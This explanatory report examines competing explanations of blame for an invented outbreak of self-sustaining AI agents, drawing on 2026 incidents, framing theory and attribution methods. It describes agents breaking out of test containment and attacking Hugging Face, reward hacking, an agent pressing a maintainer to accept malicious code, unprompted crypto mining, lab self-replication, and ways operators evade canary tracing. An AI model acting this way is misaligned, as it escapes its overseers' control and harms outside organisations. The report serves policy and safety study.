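# Who or What to Blame: Competing Explanations of an Outbreak of Self-Sustaining AI Agents

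## What a self-sustaining AI outbreak is, and how close anything has come

A self-sustaining AI agent is an AI system that obtains, without a human supplying them, the computing power and money it needs to keep running. An outbreak is a population of such agents that spreads or persists outside anyone's authorised control. No confirmed outbreak was publicly known by early November 2026, but several AI companies had disclosed that their agents attacked outside organisations during tests, and researchers had watched a model in a laboratory install AI software on one machine after another.

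If an outbreak did happen, people would disagree about its cause. Criminals might have started it for money, a prankster for amusement, or a foreign state for advantage. Some would blame the company that published the underlying model, and others would say the agents had followed their own aims. The right remedy would depend on which explanation was correct.

An invented case, called the example outbreak in this report, illustrates the dispute over blame. A security firm finds 4,000 copies of an agent running on rented and hijacked servers and covering their costs with small frauds. The agent uses a model that anyone can download. Someone started the first copy from an account in a stolen name, and that account has been inactive for six weeks. Some copies carry the instruction "keep running" and others do not.

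### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Training produces the model's weights (also called parameters), which are an enormous set of numbers. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy of them and a powerful enough computer can run it.

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, so they can cut off a customer who misbehaves. Others release open weights, which anyone can download, alter and run, and the developer cannot take them back. The agents in the example outbreak run on open weights, so no company can end the outbreak by closing an account.

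A model by itself only responds to input. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) uses "agents" for AI systems that actively pursue goals. A model becomes an agent through its harness, the software that gives it tools (such as a web browser or a payment account), a memory, permissions and a loop to act in. In this loop, the model proposes a step, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. A model that is harmless in one harness may be able to move money in another, with no change to its weights.

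The launcher is the person or group that started the first agent, whatever they intended. In a company's internal tests, the launcher and the developer are the same organisation. In the example outbreak, they probably don't know each other, and only the developer's location is known.

### Rogue and self-sovereign

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, distinguishes rogue agents from self-sovereign agents in an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. A rogue agent acts without the knowledge or approval of the people responsible for it. A self-sovereign agent has no owner who can shut it down, because its weights are not stored in any single place and it pays for its own computing. This distinction is more useful than the usage in headlines, which call almost any misbehaving agent "rogue".

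An agent can be rogue without being self-sovereign, or self-sovereign without being rogue. One that attacks a company from its developer's own computers is rogue but not self-sovereign, because an engineer can still switch it off. One that was released on purpose and funds itself through honest freelance work might be self-sovereign and break no law. The agents in the example outbreak are both. Deliberate release is plausible too. Ball says he has met people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they believe that mere computation cannot be unsafe.

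American agencies now have an official term for something close to "rogue". On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices that define a "control incident", according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The term means a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, and that neither an operator nor an adversary directed. Because of that last condition, the frauds in the example outbreak were not a control incident if the launcher ordered them.

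Ball takes "self-sovereign" from the computer scientist Dawn Song. She is one of the four researchers behind Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a preprint of March 2026 that gives such a system four properties:

- operational independence: it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight;
- resource autonomy: it acquires and spends enough money and computing power to keep going without a fixed human sponsor;
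- persistence, which Ball calls distributed presence: it can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

The preprint arranges these as a ladder, and for each rung it is worth asking what would still stop the agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
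|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Multi-step work with tools, on a sponsor's accounts | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, spend it and cover its own costs | Shutting the host or account it runs on |
| 3. Persistent | Set up new copies and hand on its keys and memory | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code as defences change | No single organisation's decision |

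An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least equals its operating cost, C, over that period (E[R] ≥ C). C is the total spent on running the model, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees, and failed attempts. In the preprint's illustration, an agent earns $5 for a job such as designing a poster and pays $0.75 to keep running. Theft makes the condition easier to meet, since a copy on a hijacked server pays no rent. Ball regards the running cost as the one brake built into the technology. Most software costs almost nothing to run once it exists, while every copy of a large model needs a lot of computing power.

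Level 3 requires viable new copies to appear faster than defenders remove old ones, or λ(spawn) > λ(takedown). Suppose defenders in the example outbreak delete 100 copies a day. If the surviving copies start 120 new ones a day, the population grows by 20 a day even as the security firm keeps cleaning servers. If they start only 80, the 4,000 copies are gone in 200 days. Neither result depends on who launched the first copy or why.

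Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but their evidence on earnings is thin, as they partly concede. They cite one agent that reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Benchmarks suggest that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks, but most test one isolated task at a time, not months of trading in an open market. Platforms also check identities and ban automated accounts, hostile text can trick an agent into sending its funds away, and an agent that rewrites its own strategy may perform worse as a result.

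Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, instead attribute an agent's sovereignty to its infrastructure. An agent that runs on a decentralised network and holds its own cryptographic keys inherits the network's resistance to being overridden. On this view, even a fairly ordinary model could be hard to stop if someone deployed it on such a network.

### The incidents of 2026

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents involving different failures. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, offers four labels that help distinguish them: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. If the labels carry their plain meanings, an agent breaks in when it enters someone else's systems, and breaks out when it leaves the enclosure its operators built for it. In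 a full escape, it ends up running where its operators cannot reach it. In an insider infiltration, the agent, or code it wrote, gains a trusted place inside an organisation.

The best-known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. Containment failed, and agents reached the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay that rejects the "rogue AI" headlines, notes that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model.

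Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. They turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure and continued until 19 July, when the company's monitoring flagged them and it began shutting the runs down. According to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. The public therefore waited five days to learn whose agents they were, even though OpenAI had the machines and the logs.

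These facts rest on better evidence than most. OpenAI published a technical report, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names three outside researchers who produced a separate analysis: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* reports that OpenAI has described much of the behaviour as reward hacking, which means pursuing a test score by unintended routes.

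The episode was not an outbreak. The weights never left OpenAI's machines, as Ball stresses in Hyperdimensional, and the agents did not try to copy them or find replacement computing power. They earned nothing and held no funds. They ran code on computers they had no permission to use, but somebody else paid for all of those computers. The agents showed about two of the four properties. They worked for days without human direction, and they adapted, for instance by adding cryptographic signatures to their messages once some of them began impersonating others. They showed neither resource autonomy nor persistence in the preprint's sense, and OpenAI could end the episode by stopping its own runs.

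In the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer, models compromised real systems without escaping containment. The executive summary of a think-tank study, on CNAS's *Reports* page, is therefore too broad when it lists both companies with OpenAI and Google DeepMind as ones whose agents "had escaped containment". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. In Meta's case, a testing error gave a model internet access before it exploited a weakness at another company.

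In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access deliberately left on and some safeguards switched off. Agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. In one, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. This comes nearest to insider infiltration, and it failed because the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Because some safeguards were off, the rate of 10 in 122 is weak evidence of how products on sale behave.

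PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue Are Becoming Increasingly* (2026), a partisan outlet's digest of other reporting, describes an earlier case involving an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training. The agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine, and the team concluded that it had not been prompted to do either. Mining can earn money, but nothing in the account suggests that the agent spent the proceeds on its own upkeep.

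None of these incidents was a full escape.

### Copying in the laboratory

Researchers have also tested directly whether models can copy themselves. Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI built RepliBench, which separately tests a model's ability to obtain resources, get hold of its weights, replicate onto new computers and stay there. The five frontier models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the components. That result is now old, and in May 2026 the research group Palisade reported an 81% success rate for one of Anthropic's models, according to the website Live in the Future. Palisade had told the agents to replicate and given them vulnerable targets with suitable hardware, so the figure measures ability under easy conditions, not inclination to replicate.

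Anthropic published its own tests on 12 October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports the results. One experiment tested whether small models could set up the software needed to run a model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. The other experiment used eight cloud machines that emulated Android devices. An agent running on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, had to spread from one to the next. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

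The test conditions weaken that result considerably. The agent moved through ports that the researchers had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target instead of a copy of itself. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. No model small enough to fit on cheap devices can yet do the copying reliably.

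Speed is another obstacle. Fifteen television boxes, at about $55 each, jointly ran one mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), so 500 tokens would take over twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours on such boxes to set up a single new host, whereas a conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Outside experts have other objections to the threat model. Anthropic expects the capability gap to narrow soon, and projects from past trends that a model of around 30 billion parameters could be capable enough by the end of 2026. That projection does not address speed. It also concerns cheap household devices, whereas the example outbreak runs on servers, which can hold larger models.

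### The CNAS study

The fullest policy treatment of the subject so far is *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It reached the general press on 4 November 2026, and Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) was among the first accounts. Hayum, whose terms differ a little from Ball's, distinguishes persistent agents, which operate outside human control but still pursue a fixed task, from sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. He classes the agents of the July incidents as persistent.

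*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026) lists the seven capabilities by which the study measures sovereignty. Hermes is an AI system that keeps a blog, so the list needs some caution. The minimum is keeping its own model hosted and revising its own directives. The other five capabilities are acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating agents, resisting shutdown and self-improvement. The minimum is stricter than the definition of a self-sustaining agent in that it includes revising directives. A copy in the example outbreak that covers its own costs under a fixed order to "keep running" is self-sustaining, but it may never have revised a directive.

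Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* describes three ways Hayum thinks an agent could become sovereign. Someone could tell it to survive, someone could give it a task so long or so hard that it never ends, or it could conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to do its task. All three could produce the same 4,000 copies, but the launcher gave the order in the first case and was perhaps only careless in the second, while in the third the agent itself inferred that it should survive.

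Hayum's study gives Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, as its example of an attempt. Conway's developers claimed to have built an AI that could earn its own existence, replicate and evolve without human help. Hayum notes that agents' abilities were limited then and have advanced considerably since. The early November accounts of his study mention no confirmed sovereign agent. Hermes quotes the study: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

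Hayum makes eight recommendations, including tests for sovereign capabilities, secure environments for studying such agents, and stronger identity and payment checks. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, a Serbian report on the study, adds two that would apply to particular parties: a US-led international effort to restrict the release of open weights, and liability for those who build and release sovereign agents. The first would bind developers who publish their models, while the second would work only if someone can find whoever released the agent.

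## What a frame is and the five stories an outbreak invites

If the example outbreak were real, the police, the security firm, the model's developer and the developer's critics could study the same 4,000 copies and give different accounts of what happened. Communication researchers call such an account a frame.

### Entman's definition

The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as choosing certain parts of a situation and making those parts "more salient" than the rest. By salient he meant noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection promotes a particular view of the matter, and Entman divided that view into four functions. His example was the cold-war frame in American news, which performed all of them:

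- define the problem, meaning who or what is doing something and at what cost (a civil war abroad);
- diagnose the cause (communist rebels);
- make a moral judgement (atheistic aggression);
- suggest a remedy and predict its effects (American support for the other side).

A text need not do all four, and many of its sentences will do none. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) used the scheme to code public discussion of generative AI, and the coders found that their categories of cause often overlapped.

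Press coverage of the July attack on Hugging Face is a good example of selection. The evidence included the agents' messages and roughly 1,300 long transcripts, so the outside investigators gave parts of the analysis to AI systems. Grinbaum (2026) notes in *The Hermon Moment* that within days of the investigators' study, the press was writing about a "swarm" and a "hive mind". In the logs, several agents acted as coordinators, and one of the major ones was not the primary coordinator of the attack. Readers can more easily blame a hive mind, which is a single character, than 700 agents with a changing set of coordinators.

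Entman, citing the sociologist William Gamson, adds that a frame gains power when people express it in a standard term. Anyone who then uses a different term risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. "Rogue AI" may be becoming such a term. Still, a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring their own beliefs to it.

### Stone's causal stories

People who disagree about blame mostly disagree about what caused the problem. In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone starts from the premise that people treat a bad situation as a public problem only once they believe that human action caused it and could change it. She sorts the stories people tell about causes by whether the action was purposeful or unguided, and whether anyone intended the consequences.

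| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause: cigarette makers keep selling tobacco after receiving evidence of harm | Inadvertent cause: a school reform meant to close achievement gaps drains money from programmes for gifted pupils |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: an official applies a rule to the letter, without using any discretion | Accidental cause: a hurricane or an earthquake |

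Most of these examples come from *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook account of Stone's scheme. It also shows how loose the boundaries between the scheme's categories are. It counts equipment failures as mechanical causes, although nobody intends a failure. Its example is the false missile warning that Hawaii sent out in 2018. Human error caused the warning, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it.

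AI agents fit the table badly. In a later version of her scheme, Stone described mechanical causes as things with no will of their own that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". Developers train models, but perhaps nobody trained this one to commit fraud or copy itself. The parties dispute whether its action counts as "unguided".

One copy of an agent might carry the instruction "keep running" and pay for its server through fraud. If whoever launched it wanted the fraud, the agent is an instrument and the cause is mechanical. If they only wanted a long job to finish, the cause is inadvertent. If a bug in the harness kept restarting and duplicating the agent, the cause is accidental. Someone who thinks the agent chose fraud to survive will call the cause intentional, which puts the agent in a role that Stone's scheme gives to people.

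The amount of human guidance also varies. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) separates three kinds of cases: the human sets both the goal and the means, the human sets the goal and the AI picks the means, or the AI sets both. A copy that turns to fraud because it was told only to keep running belongs in the middle group. Participants in the study judged the AI more causally responsible than the human even in that group.

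Other agents can also supply the guidance. Grinbaum describes an agent in the logs of the July incident that had promised to join an experiment because the result would be useful to the others, even though the experiment might end its run. When it asked for a delay, another agent reminded it of its promise, and its written reasoning ended with a decision to comply. No human had asked for this, and it wasn't the agent's assigned task. Stone's table has no obvious place for an action guided by a group of agents.

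Anyone who uses the table must also decide whose action it describes. In an outbreak there are at least three candidates: the developer, the launcher and the agent. *Science, Politics, & Environmental Policy*, a set of university course notes on Stone's article, repeats her point that people can always choose which link in a chain of causes to address, and that "different choices locate the responsibility and burden of reform differently".

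### Five stories about 4,000 copies

The example outbreak is invented, so it is not evidence for any of the stories, but it lets readers compare interpretations of the same facts. Investigators know how the copies run and cover their costs. They don't know who launched the copies, what the launcher wanted, or why only some carry the instruction.

| Story | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
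| Crime | Fraud and stolen computing on a large scale | A launcher who wanted money | The launcher is guilty and the agent is a tool | Arrests, seizure of funds, stricter identity and payment checks |
| Prank | A stunt that got out of hand | A launcher who wanted amusement or attention | Irresponsible, though perhaps not malicious | Clean-up and penalties for careless launches |
| Foreign attack | A threat to national security | A hostile state, or people working for it | Aggression | Sanctions, retaliation, stronger defences |
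| Open-weight recklessness | A dangerous capability that nobody can recall | The developer's decision to publish the weights | The developer gambled with other people's safety | Tests before release, limits on release, liability for developers |
| AI agency | Agents that sustain themselves against human wishes | Goals or dispositions that the model acquired | Developers built something they could not control | Slower development, research into models' goals, tests for self-sustaining behaviour |

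Entman thought that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. The five stories leave out a launcher who meant no harm but set the agent up badly, yet bad setup explains a good deal of what happened in the tests at Anthropic and Meta. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a smaller case, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left it unusable. The harness can also be at fault, for instance when an agent fails to fix a bug because the harness did not show it all the error messages. Mundane explanations like these are worth considering before any of the five stories.

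### Which stories can be true together

Two stories can both be true if they concern different steps that led to the outbreak. A criminal may have launched the agents, and the developer may have been reckless to publish a model that made the crime easy. Someone who believes both can consistently support prosecution and limits on release. The charge of recklessness against the developer would apply equally if a prankster or a foreign state had launched the agents, because the developer decided to publish the model before the launcher did anything.

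The crime, prank and foreign attack stories compete because each gives a different explanation of who launched the agents and why. In their pure forms, at most one of them is true of any one launcher. Real cases may be mixed, since a state can hire criminals and a prankster can decide to keep the money. The copies with the instruction and the copies without it might also come from two launches, in which case two of these stories could be right about different copies.

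The AI agency story has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, somebody started the agents for human reasons, and the agents then went further than that person wanted. This is compatible with every other story and fits the prank story particularly well, since a prankster may have expected a dozen copies and got 4,000. In the strong version, nobody wanted an outbreak and the agents' own aims produced it, which rules out a criminal or a state that ordered the agents to spread.

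One outbreak can involve both misuse and misalignment, so it helps to classify each act separately. The launcher may have ordered the frauds, which would make them misuse, while nobody ordered the copies to evade removal. If the evasion came from goals or dispositions the model had acquired that neither the developer nor the launcher wanted, it was misalignment.

Compatible stories still compete for attention. Entman's example is the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, which was between going to war soon and trying sanctions first, with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait barely appeared, and because few people heard the case for it, politicians felt no pressure to consider it. In the same way, a debate over whether to arrest the launcher or retaliate against a foreign government could leave little attention for limits on model releases, even if nobody argued against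 such limits.

### Frames, lies and findings

A finding is a claim that evidence has established, for example, that the first account used a stolen identity. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. If the security firm had counted 400 copies and announced 4,000, that would be a lie. A frame can consist entirely of true statements.

An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows that two true descriptions of the same options can lead people to choose differently. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Given this description, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same options by the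 number of deaths, so that the certain one meant 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

The same can happen with an outbreak. A police chief says that a thief set up a fraud operation using stolen servers. A critic of open weights says that a company published a model it could not take back and that thousands of copies are now loose. Each could accept everything the other says, but they disagree about which cause matters, and so about who should have to change.

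For the same reason, a few contrary facts do not balance a one-sided report. Entman distinguishes between including scattered opposing facts and challenging the dominant frame. Suppose a newspaper calls the outbreak a foreign attack and mentions near the end that anyone could have downloaded the model. Most readers will still think the outbreak was a foreign attack. To challenge that frame, the reporter would have to give equal prominence to a rival account with its own cause and remedy.

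Evidence can still test parts of a frame. The diagnosis of a cause and the predicted effect of a remedy are both factual claims. For example, people who tell the crime story may predict that arresting the launcher will end the outbreak. They will be wrong if the surviving copies keep replacing themselves without the launcher. The moral judgement depends instead on what people value, as does part of the definition of the problem. Each of the five stories contains both kinds of claim.

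The crime story is false if the launcher never sought to profit. Investigators could test this by tracing the money. If all of it went to server rental and the launcher had no access to the accounts, greed would be a poor explanation, though the frauds would still be crimes. Payment records could not refute the view that the right response to a crime is to punish whoever set it in motion.

The prank story would fail if there were evidence that the launcher had moved the takings into a private account or had planned for months to live off them. No records could settle how far a playful motive excuses the harm, because that is a moral question.

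The foreign attack story is harder to refute because a government that hires outsiders will try to hide the link. A private launcher with no official contacts would count heavily against the story, but a failure to find contacts proves little. People who tell this story may then claim instead that the foreign state tolerated the launcher or benefited from the outbreak. That is a different accusation, and it could be true of a state that did nothing. Even with good evidence, a country would still have to judge whether to treat small frauds by people a state hired as an attack or as a matter for the police.

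Blaming the release of open weights assumes that the outbreak would not have happened without it. That assumption is wrong if whoever launched the agents could just as easily have used another, equally capable model. Calling the release "reckless" adds a claim about what the developer knew or ignored, and records of thorough testing that found no warning signs would weaken that claim. People could accept either finding and still disagree about how much risk of this kind the benefits of open release can justify.

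The copies without the instruction are the most important evidence for judging the AI agency story. If they inherited the order through an earlier copy's memory, or if the launcher's harness restarts them automatically, the agents' own aims would explain little. An agent's written statement that it wanted to survive would not prove the story true either. Grinbaum treats reasoning traces, the text in which an agent works through what to do, as records of the reasons it gave, which may not be what drove its behaviour. Even people who agreed on everything in a complete log could still disagree about one thing. If training gave the model a tendency to keep itself running, some would call that the agent's own aim and others would call it a defect in the developer's product.

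## Tracing agents to a machine, a model and a person

The crime, prank and foreign attack explanations differ on who launched the agents, so choosing between them requires identifying the launcher. Investigators need to find out which machines the agents ran on, which model they used, which account started or paid for them, who controlled that account, and on whose behalf that person acted. They can be nearly certain of one answer without knowing anything about the next.

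Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, who study cyber conflict, made a similar point about ordinary hacking in "Attributing Cyber Attacks" (2015). They described attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels: how the intrusion worked, what the attack as a whole looked like, and who was responsible and why. People had often treated it as a technical problem that was either solvable or not. Confidence can be high on one level and low on another. It also depends on how much time and skill investigators have, and on how much a government thinks is at stake.

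### The evidence for each answer

| Question | Evidence | Who holds it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines? | Server logs, network traffic, rental records | Hosting companies and victims | Copies move, and a hijacked server leads to another victim |
| Which model? | The weights on a seized server, or a fingerprint (characteristic responses to test questions) | Whoever has the server; the developer | Someone has altered the weights, or thousands of people have downloaded them |
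| Which account? | Sign-up details, payments, logs of requests to a hosted model | Hosting, payment and AI companies | The identity is stolen, or the agents run their own weights and no AI company has a log |
| Which person? | Login addresses, money trails, seized devices, captured prompts | Internet companies, banks, police | The person used intermediaries or has stopped using the account |
| On whose behalf? | Payments to the launcher, private messages, intelligence | Banks and intelligence agencies | The sponsor paid indirectly, or there was no sponsor |

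Agents that move between providers are much harder to trace through their accounts. Each hosting company has records of only a few weeks of an agent's activity, and the next company may be in another country. Agents that can open accounts also pose a problem that human hackers don't, because the account that rents a server may belong to an earlier copy of the agent, which got its own server through a still earlier copy. Investigators would have to follow the chain back to the first account before they reached anything a person had done.

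A prompt captured from a seized server shows what text the agent was working from, but the launcher may not have written it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how something an agent merely observed and stored can later act as an instruction.

### Tracing an agent through its model provider

Many agents send requests to a company that hosts their model, and the company logs each request against a customer's account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent using those logs.

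Chocron and colleagues address the split of evidence between an agent's victim and the provider of its model. The victim sees what the agent does but can't tell which provider's model is behind it. The provider sees the requests and the account, but not what the agent does with the answers. Investigators can already connect the two through platform records, financial trails and legal process. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents but think it is too slow for the number of incidents that agents will cause.

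Their method relies on a canary, a recognisable signal that someone plants in material the agent will read. It has four steps:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, secretly picks some signals from a list and puts them in the agent's path. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the material, and sends providers the signals and a narrow time window.
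3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. The authority never sees other customers' sessions.
4. The provider draws up a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can then warn or suspend a customer, or pass the list to the authority.

The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented reference number in a support message. When nobody filtered the agent's input, the researchers recovered every reference number they had planted in conversations. A malicious operator can defeat this kind of canary by having software reword everything before it reaches the model.

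For such operators, Chocron and colleagues use properties of meaning that the agent needs to do its job, such as a caller's mood or the topic of a page. A single property is too common to identify anyone, so the authority plants a combination of k properties, and the provider reports any session that contains at least m of them. The list in the conversation tests had 30 properties. There are 142,506 ways to choose five from 30, so an operator can't easily guess which ones the authority planted. A higher m produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

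With five properties planted, the method found about 97% of the web pages that carried them, and 96.4% of both the conversations and the hacking sessions. It also wrongly matched 10.6% of web pages, 1.5% of conversations and 3.6% of hacking sessions that had no planted properties. These false matches are a serious problem for a large provider, because if 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 of them. Requiring six properties out of nine cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the method then found only 79% of the conversations with planted properties. The provider would still have to investigate each match.

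The results may also overstate how well the method works. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect, and the conversations were synthetic. An operator who knew the full list of properties could cut detection in conversations from 96.4% to 19.2% by rewriting incoming messages. But in a related test, rewriting removed more than a quarter of the messages' names and numbers, which an agent may well need.

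The method cannot trace an agent that runs downloaded weights on its own server, because no provider receives its requests. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from the start, arguing that even malicious operators tend to rent hosted models, which are the most capable and the easiest to use. The method does cover an open-weight model if a company hosts it for customers. In the example outbreak, providers could trace a copy that rented access to its model but not one that ran the weights itself.

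Fingerprints can show which model an agent uses, and so can watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output. But neither can distinguish between the many people who use the same model.

### Five days without a culprit

The July attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of this because people discussed the attacker for five days before anyone could name it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attacker's behaviour in some detail. Staff had more than 17,000 logged events and had reconstructed a timeline. They thought the agents used a harness designed for security research. They did not know which model the agents used, and wrote that it might be "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". (Jailbreaking a model means getting it to ignore its safety rules.) They also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

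Most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release, and OpenAI had itself disabled safeguards for the test. Both possibilities were wrong because neither accounted for a developer testing its own model.

The machines and accounts used in the attack could also have led investigators to people who had nothing to do with it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The agents had staged the attack from an insecure app on a third company's cloud service. They also used Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found exposed on the internet.

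On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack. The article mentioned state hackers and criminals only as groups that were starting to develop similar tools. It also reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. The same day, Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had not published its indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other companies, including OpenAI, could have compared with their own logs.

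Security vendors discussed the attacker's methods and defences. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Chris Boehm of Zero Networks compared the attacker to a burglar who never sleeps and tries a thousand doors at once. Rohit Valia, chief executive of Tumeryk, recommended trust scores to verify that nobody had altered a model, although Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models.

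Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's council of science and technology advisers, argued that safety restrictions were putting American models at a disadvantage.

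None of these reports accused a particular country or gang, which was sensible given the evidence, but people were already proposing remedies. Hugging Face's advice hardly changed once it knew who the attacker was. On 16 July it told defenders to have ready a capable model they could run themselves. On 21 July its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

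The two companies identified the attacker partly by luck. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, apparently without suspecting its own agents. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents on 19 July, and the next day the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then judged that the two incidents were probably the same, and announced this on 21 July.

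Even then the companies described the break-in differently, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out. OpenAI emphasised stolen credentials, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later technical report includes both.

Hugging Face did not trace the attack to OpenAI from the traffic alone. It learned the source when the two companies talked, which both were willing to do. Someone who launched agents and wanted to stay hidden would not make contact.

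### Knowing who acted without knowing why

After OpenAI came forward, there was little doubt about whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, but people still disagreed about why the agents did it. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) cover 18 incidents and give separate confidence grades for whose agents were responsible and why the agents acted.

The first grade, actor attribution, measures confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions. It covers less than the five questions, since a high grade doesn't mean anyone has identified a person. The second grade measures confidence in the stated reason for the actions, and it is high only when a controlled comparison or independent corroboration supports that reason.

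Lemieux and Abouzeid group the incidents into 16 rows. Thirteen have a high grade for who acted, but only one has a high grade for why. That row covers pricing experiments in which AI agents kept prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Researchers can repeat an experiment with one condition changed, which is much harder to do with a real attack.

The Hugging Face attack gets a high grade for who carried it out, but a medium grade for why, because three investigations reached different explanations. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test's answers. METR found that most of the agents that joined were curious about how the scoring worked and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it.

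One incident has low grades for both. An agent proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected it. A blog post attacking the maintainer then appeared under the agent's name. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. Lemieux and Abouzeid give this as the reason for their low grade on who acted, presumably because the operator may have contributed to the post.

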